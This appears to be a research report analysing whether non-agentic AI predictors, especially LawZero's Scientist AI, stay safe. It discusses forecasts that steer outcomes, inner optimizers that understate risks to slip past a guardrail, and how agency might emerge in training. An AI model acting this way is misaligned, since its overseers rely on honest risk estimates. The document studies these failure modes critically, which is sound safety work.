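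A surrounding program can also turn forecasts into actions without changing the predictor. The program lists possible actions, asks what would follow each one and chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score:

Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × *U*(outcome).

The predictor supplies the probabilities *P*, and the programmer chooses the scoring function *U*. MuZero's tree search works on a similar principle. In *Social World Models* (2025), one language model predicts how other people and the environment would respond to a proposed action, and another revises the action based on that prediction. The combined system looks only one step ahead, but it chooses actions for their expected effects even if the predictor has no goal.

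Programmers can at least read the goal of such a program. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator can model how the world changes without containing a planner, and that acting well requires exploration, a well-specified reward, safety measures and search in addition to accurate forecasts. A safe predictor therefore doesn't guarantee a safe system, but turning a predictor into a capable agent may take considerable work.

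Feedback from deployment could encourage a predictor to steer outcomes even if nobody intends to build an agent. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a shop will run out of a product. If it forecasts 50%, shoppers behave normally and the product runs out half the time. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to buy it and it runs out 90% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the average log loss is 0.69 for the first and 0.33 for the second, because the shoppers' reaction makes the outcome easier to predict.

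Ordinary training on the recorded outcomes wouldn't necessarily move the system from 50% to 90%, since each forecast already matches the events it causes. But if developers deployed several versions and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would select the version that caused the rush. That version might have no plan to influence anyone, but repeated selection would favour any network that could work out which forecasts people will act on, and a routine learned for modelling people would help with that.

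Developers can avoid this selection by training the predictor, and choosing between versions of it, using only data that its outputs never influenced. Training would then not favor a network for steering events. But it also wouldn't penalize a network that had come to pursue an outcome for some other reason, as long as its predictions on the training data stayed accurate.

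## Testing a safety argument for non-agentic predictors against the planning results

A predictor trained only on fixed data could still acquire a harmful goal by accident. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such accidents would be extremely rare under suitable training. Their case that a predictor can stay free of goals is the most developed so far, and it includes a mathematical bound on the chance of failure. The Sokoban agents are a useful test of this argument because training reliably produced planners, although random networks presumably almost never plan.

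### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI is a proposal from LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare it to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without preferring that it fall anywhere. They want a very intelligent system with few available actions and no goals of its own. The design has three stages:

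1. **Contextualization.** A program rewrites the training text so that every record is true. A website's statement that the Earth is flat becomes a record that the website made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts.
2. **Prediction.** A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ), where *D*ₙ is the training data and *P*₀ is a broad prior that favours simpler explanations. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is.
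3. **Deployment.** Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It first asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This check is the guardrail.

Contextualization should let a user ask whether a claim is true, whereas a language model might only predict what a person would say about it. It should also keep the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people who wrote the text. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished algorithm, and report no experiments. Their Predictor also doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, so the argument doesn't cover the models that companies use today.

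### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a predictor's outputs never influence which predictor is selected. Training on reward, as was done with the DRC, breaks this rule, and so does choosing between released predictors by comparing their errors after release. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) also rules out anticipated effects, because a system trained to reduce its future errors might bias its answers so that engineers give it more computing power.

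The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In the earlier example of a shop, a published forecast of 50% and one of 90% would both come true. A Scientist AI would estimate the chance of a shortage for each forecast *q* it might publish, and the scaffold would look for a forecast that matches its own effect:

*q* = *Q*(shortage | publish *q*).

Both forecasts satisfy this equation, so the scaffold needs an explicit rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the lower estimated risk of harm. People can then audit the code that makes the choice. However, the Predictor has to estimate the effects of forecasts that nobody published, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem.

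Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ*Q* is the predictor with its answers relabelled in the same way, an objective *J* is consequence-invariant when

*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*) for every such σ.

An objective that rewarded a predictor for bringing about heads would score the relabelled predictor differently, so it would fail.

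In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor with the required symmetry can't drive the number to 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many symmetrical alternatives an outcome has, which the paper doesn't analyse. For example, shutting an AI system down and leaving it on are not obviously interchangeable. The paper also leaves open how the symmetry relates to the simpler rule against signals about consequences.

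### The bound

The bound covers a harm *H* that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail, compared with never answering, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen threshold. The log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of *H*. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors or very large ones.

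They sort predictors into loss bands, which are groups whose predictions are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the dangerous share at the start is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The dangerous share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

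Suppose R_shell is 10⁻¹², so at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band. If training can multiply this share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply it by 100 billion, the chance could be as high as 10%. With a factor of 10 trillion, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

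The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and nobody can compute either factor directly. So its practical value depends on separate, less formal arguments that both factors are small.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk, Bengio makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play finds a winning strategy with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

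The paper warns that the chatbot figure is only illustrative, and an appendix replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each query, of which *m* matter for the harm. In the simplest case, where every direction is equally likely, an average share *m*/*d* of the total squared error falls on the harmful dimensions. The chance that this share reaches a higher value *v* is at most

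exp[−(*d*/2) · *D*], where *D* = *v* ln(*v* / (*m*/*d*)) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*) / (1 − *m*/*d*)).

If 100 of 10,000 queries matter, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of 5%, *D* is about 0.041 and the chance is at most about e⁻²⁰⁶, or 10⁻⁹⁰.

The full version adds corrections for uneven starting weights, for the number of harmful patterns and for training. The training correction, *K*, measures how well the information available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, could single out dangerous predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues expect *K* to grow with *m* and not with the much larger *d*. But in this example, ignoring the other corrections, raising *K* from 100 to 200 raises the bound from about 10⁻⁴⁶ to about 0.2%. Rough proportionality between *K* and *m* is therefore not reassuring without an estimate of the ratio.

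Increasing the number of queries, *d*, doesn't necessarily help either. With a million queries, the same 100 critical ones and a threshold still five times the average share, the exponent hardly changes, from 206 to 202. The exponent would grow with *d* if danger always required 5% of the total error, but 100 harmful answers are no less harmful when the system also answers more harmless questions.

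### An optimizer hidden in the weights

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that training might produce an inner optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. They reply that the source of the Predictor's errors doesn't matter. At the exact optimum of training, the Predictor would equal the honest posterior. Before that point, an inner optimizer could cause *H* only through a coordinated pattern of false safety estimates, and their bound includes every predictor with such a pattern, whatever produced it.

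The reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't show that the factors are small. Independent errors rarely match, but one internal routine that consistently understates a certain risk could produce thousands of matching errors. The paper also acknowledges that the network might hold beliefs that its verbal explanations don't express. It describes the remaining concern as "an implementation-level inner optimizer" that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

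Bengio and colleagues argue that such an optimizer would either show in the explanations or cause the high-loss, coordinated errors that the bound addresses. But the average loss needn't be high. Suppose a Predictor assigns a 1% probability to each of 10,000 harms whose posterior probability is 50%. Each error adds about 1.6 to the loss on its query. Spread over a billion equally weighted queries, the errors raise the average loss by only 0.000016. The design requires a minimum training weight for safety-related queries, which would increase the penalty, but an optimizer could still confine its errors to a small fraction of those queries. Bengio and colleagues accept in their discussion of loss bands that localized errors can remain within a band.

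In response to an earlier paper on Scientist AI, the forum user raymond d objected that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world didn't fit reality, even if all its predictions were accurate. The 2026 design allows for part of this, since it deliberately trains the Predictor to model the effects of its own answers. Under its safety argument, though, modelling those effects doesn't give the Predictor a reason to choose between them.

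### What the Sokoban agents imply about rarity

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss the Sokoban agents, so applying their argument to these agents is this report's inference. To test the argument, we can replace "dangerous" with "plans internally" and ask whether the rarity of such agents would have led us to predict what training produced.

Planners are presumably very rare among randomly initialized DRCs. The probability that random moves would follow one particular 30-move solution is 4⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, and for 100 such levels it is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. Yet the FAR.AI team found route-extending kernels in all five networks it examined, because networks that planned earned more reward. MuZero likewise learned to play Go very well, despite the odds of 10⁻²⁰⁰ in Bengio's calculation. The rarity of planners among random networks therefore doesn't prevent training from producing one. Accurate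 predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the Scientist AI proposal depends on training to produce one.

The Sokoban case also shows why multiplying the probabilities of separate choices makes a combination of them seem rarer than it is. The DRC reuses the same kernels everywhere, so changing a few weights can alter thousands of moves together. A predictor's errors also come from shared weights, so a small change could alter many of them together too.

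R_shell measures rarity within a loss band, while the Sokoban estimate concerns all random networks. Suppose that 1,000 of 10¹⁵ random DRCs plan, and that 1,200 of the 10¹⁵ solve nearly all levels, including 900 of the planners. Only one network in a trillion plans overall, but 75% of the high-scoring ones do. Training that found high-scoring networks without favouring planners among them would still produce a planner three times out of four. Nobody knows whether planners are common among random networks with high scores or whether training multiplied their share there. R_shell would be large in the first case and C in the second, so the bound would not have been reassuring in either.

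Defenders of Scientist AI can reasonably reply that planning in Sokoban raised the reward, so training directly favoured it. If a predictor understates risks to bring about a harm, the harm does not reduce its training loss, and the false estimates slightly increase it. Consequence-invariant training removes the signal that produced the Sokoban planners. The Sokoban results are therefore not a counterexample to the safety argument as a whole, but they show that it depends almost entirely on the claim that training doesn't favour dangerous behaviour, even indirectly.

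### From a planning routine to a dangerous predictor

Prediction loss may still favour planning routines, as in the example of a network that forecasts a Sokoban player's moves. Training could therefore supply part of what a dangerous predictor needs without ever rewarding danger. Several things would have to be added:

- The routine would have to treat the predictor's own answers as actions with effects.
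- The network would need some criterion for ranking those effects, and would have to choose answers by that criterion at the expense of accuracy.
- The criterion would have to favour the same harm across many separate queries, and the network would have to lower the guardrail's risk estimates to match.
- The resulting errors would have to cost so little in training that further updates didn't remove them.

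The Predictor's design supplies much of the first item, since it learns to answer questions about what would follow if it gave a certain answer. The Predictor is furthest from having the second. A DRC learned to choose between routes because reward made that choice useful, whereas a predictor has no comparable use for a preference between outcomes. On the third, Bengio and colleagues point out that their Predictor keeps no memory between queries. This makes it harder to maintain a developing strategy, but the Predictor uses the same weights for every query, so a fixed bias could act consistently without memory.

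A rough calculation shows how a useful ability could affect the bound. Suppose one random predictor in 10¹² has a suitable planning routine, and one in a million of those also has everything else needed for danger. The dangerous share is then 10⁻¹⁸ before training. If training gives nearly every predictor the routine but doesn't affect the other conditions, the share rises to about 10⁻⁶, a trillionfold increase without any training signal that favoured harm. If the routine was already common among random predictors with equally low loss, the dangerous share of those predictors was about 10⁻⁶ from the start. In both cases, the relevant figure is how rare the other conditions are among predictors that can plan.

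The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and no experiment has measured the real one, though a value that low would still be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues suggest two tests. Among predictors with similar loss, researchers could test whether gradients, curvature or other information used in training predicts which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. Accurate predictions would suggest that training could concentrate on that group by accident. Researchers could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

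LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This is plausible near the honest posterior, where a predictor has little room for coordinated errors. But earlier in training, better prediction could also bring better planning routines, so a more accurate intermediate version wouldn't necessarily be safer.

### A claim that agency emerges spontaneously

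Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that agency has a high probability of emerging spontaneously when developers train large models. If so, C_bad might be enormous even without a reward for outcomes. The paper measures agency by closeness to an ideal function:

*A* = α · *L*(curiosity) + β · *L*(empowerment) + γ · *L*(mesa).

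Curiosity is an internal reward for finding situations that the agent predicts badly. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about its later situation, so it is high when the agent has many options with predictable results. The last term covers the goals of any mesa-optimizers inside the system. Kapelko argues that *A* is smooth and convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and that training can therefore approach it quickly.

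The formal results don't support the conclusion. Kapelko asserts convexity without proving it, and a function that is convex in a network's outputs usually isn't convex in its weights. For example, if a network's output is the product of two weights and its error is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)², the error is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 halfway between them, which can't happen with a convex function. Smoothness is doubtful too, because empowerment involves a maximum over possible behaviours, and a maximum of smooth functions can have a kink, as max(*x*, −*x*) does at zero.

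A more serious problem is that the convergence rates don't support the claim about spontaneous emergence. Some of the results Kapelko cites concern how large a network must be to approximate a given smooth function. Others concern how fast an algorithm can minimize a function when it works on that function directly. Neither kind covers a network that trains on something else, such as prediction loss. To support the claim, Kapelko would have to show that reducing an ordinary training loss also moves a network towards *A*.

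The paper expects agency to emerge, even though it estimates that agentic functions are extremely rare. For functions with values between 0 and *M* at *n* points, it puts the share within ε of the ideal agentic function at about (2ε/*M*)ⁿ. For a model with 20 layers and 10 billion parameters, it sets ε at 10⁻³⁶⁰. If *M* is 1, ten points are enough to reduce the share to about 10⁻³⁵⁹⁷. Kapelko attributes this to the size of the function space. The estimate isn't evidence for Scientist AI, because the formula gives the same tiny share for functions within ε of almost any given function, including an honest predictor's.

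The paper reports no experiments. Its comparison with known behaviour matches six common instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity or empowerment. Agency might still emerge during prediction training, but Kapelko's argument gives little reason to think that this is more likely.

### Agents and other risks outside the bound

Even if both factors were tiny, the bound would cover only harm from goals or coordinated errors within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and interactions between Predictors. They also measure danger by the posterior's estimates, not by what would actually happen. If a hazard isn't evident from the training data, the posterior may give it too low a probability, and a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly would still count as safe.

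The guardrail leaves another gap because it checks each answer separately. Suppose a harm has a probability of 0.1%, and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.05, just below the limit for a single answer. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and the probability reaches about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable answers could combine this way. They therefore make a separate assumption that the honest posterior's guarded answers stay within the overall limit, and say that a real deployment would have to establish how individual risks add up.

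The most important exclusion in practice is agents built around the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty* allows a scaffold to search the web or run experiments if its goals are explicit, but leaves the safety of such agents to later work. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that an honest predictor could become an agent if a program used it to estimate how likely each action was to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. He said he had been working on extending the guarantees to such agents, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research.

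A scaffold with no ability to act could also lead to an agent indirectly. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that involves building an agent to do it. The guardrail might block the plan, but only if the designers had specified the relevant harm and the Predictor detected the danger.

According to the same post, a system that can't act will be worse at science, because passive observation often can't distinguish a cause from a correlation. Bengio and colleagues answer a similar objection by letting the scaffold or people gather new information for the Predictor. Developers might still be tempted to train the Predictor itself on the results of its actions. Bengio and colleagues write that this would bring back the selection for consequences that the design aims to exclude, and their safety argument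 would no longer apply.
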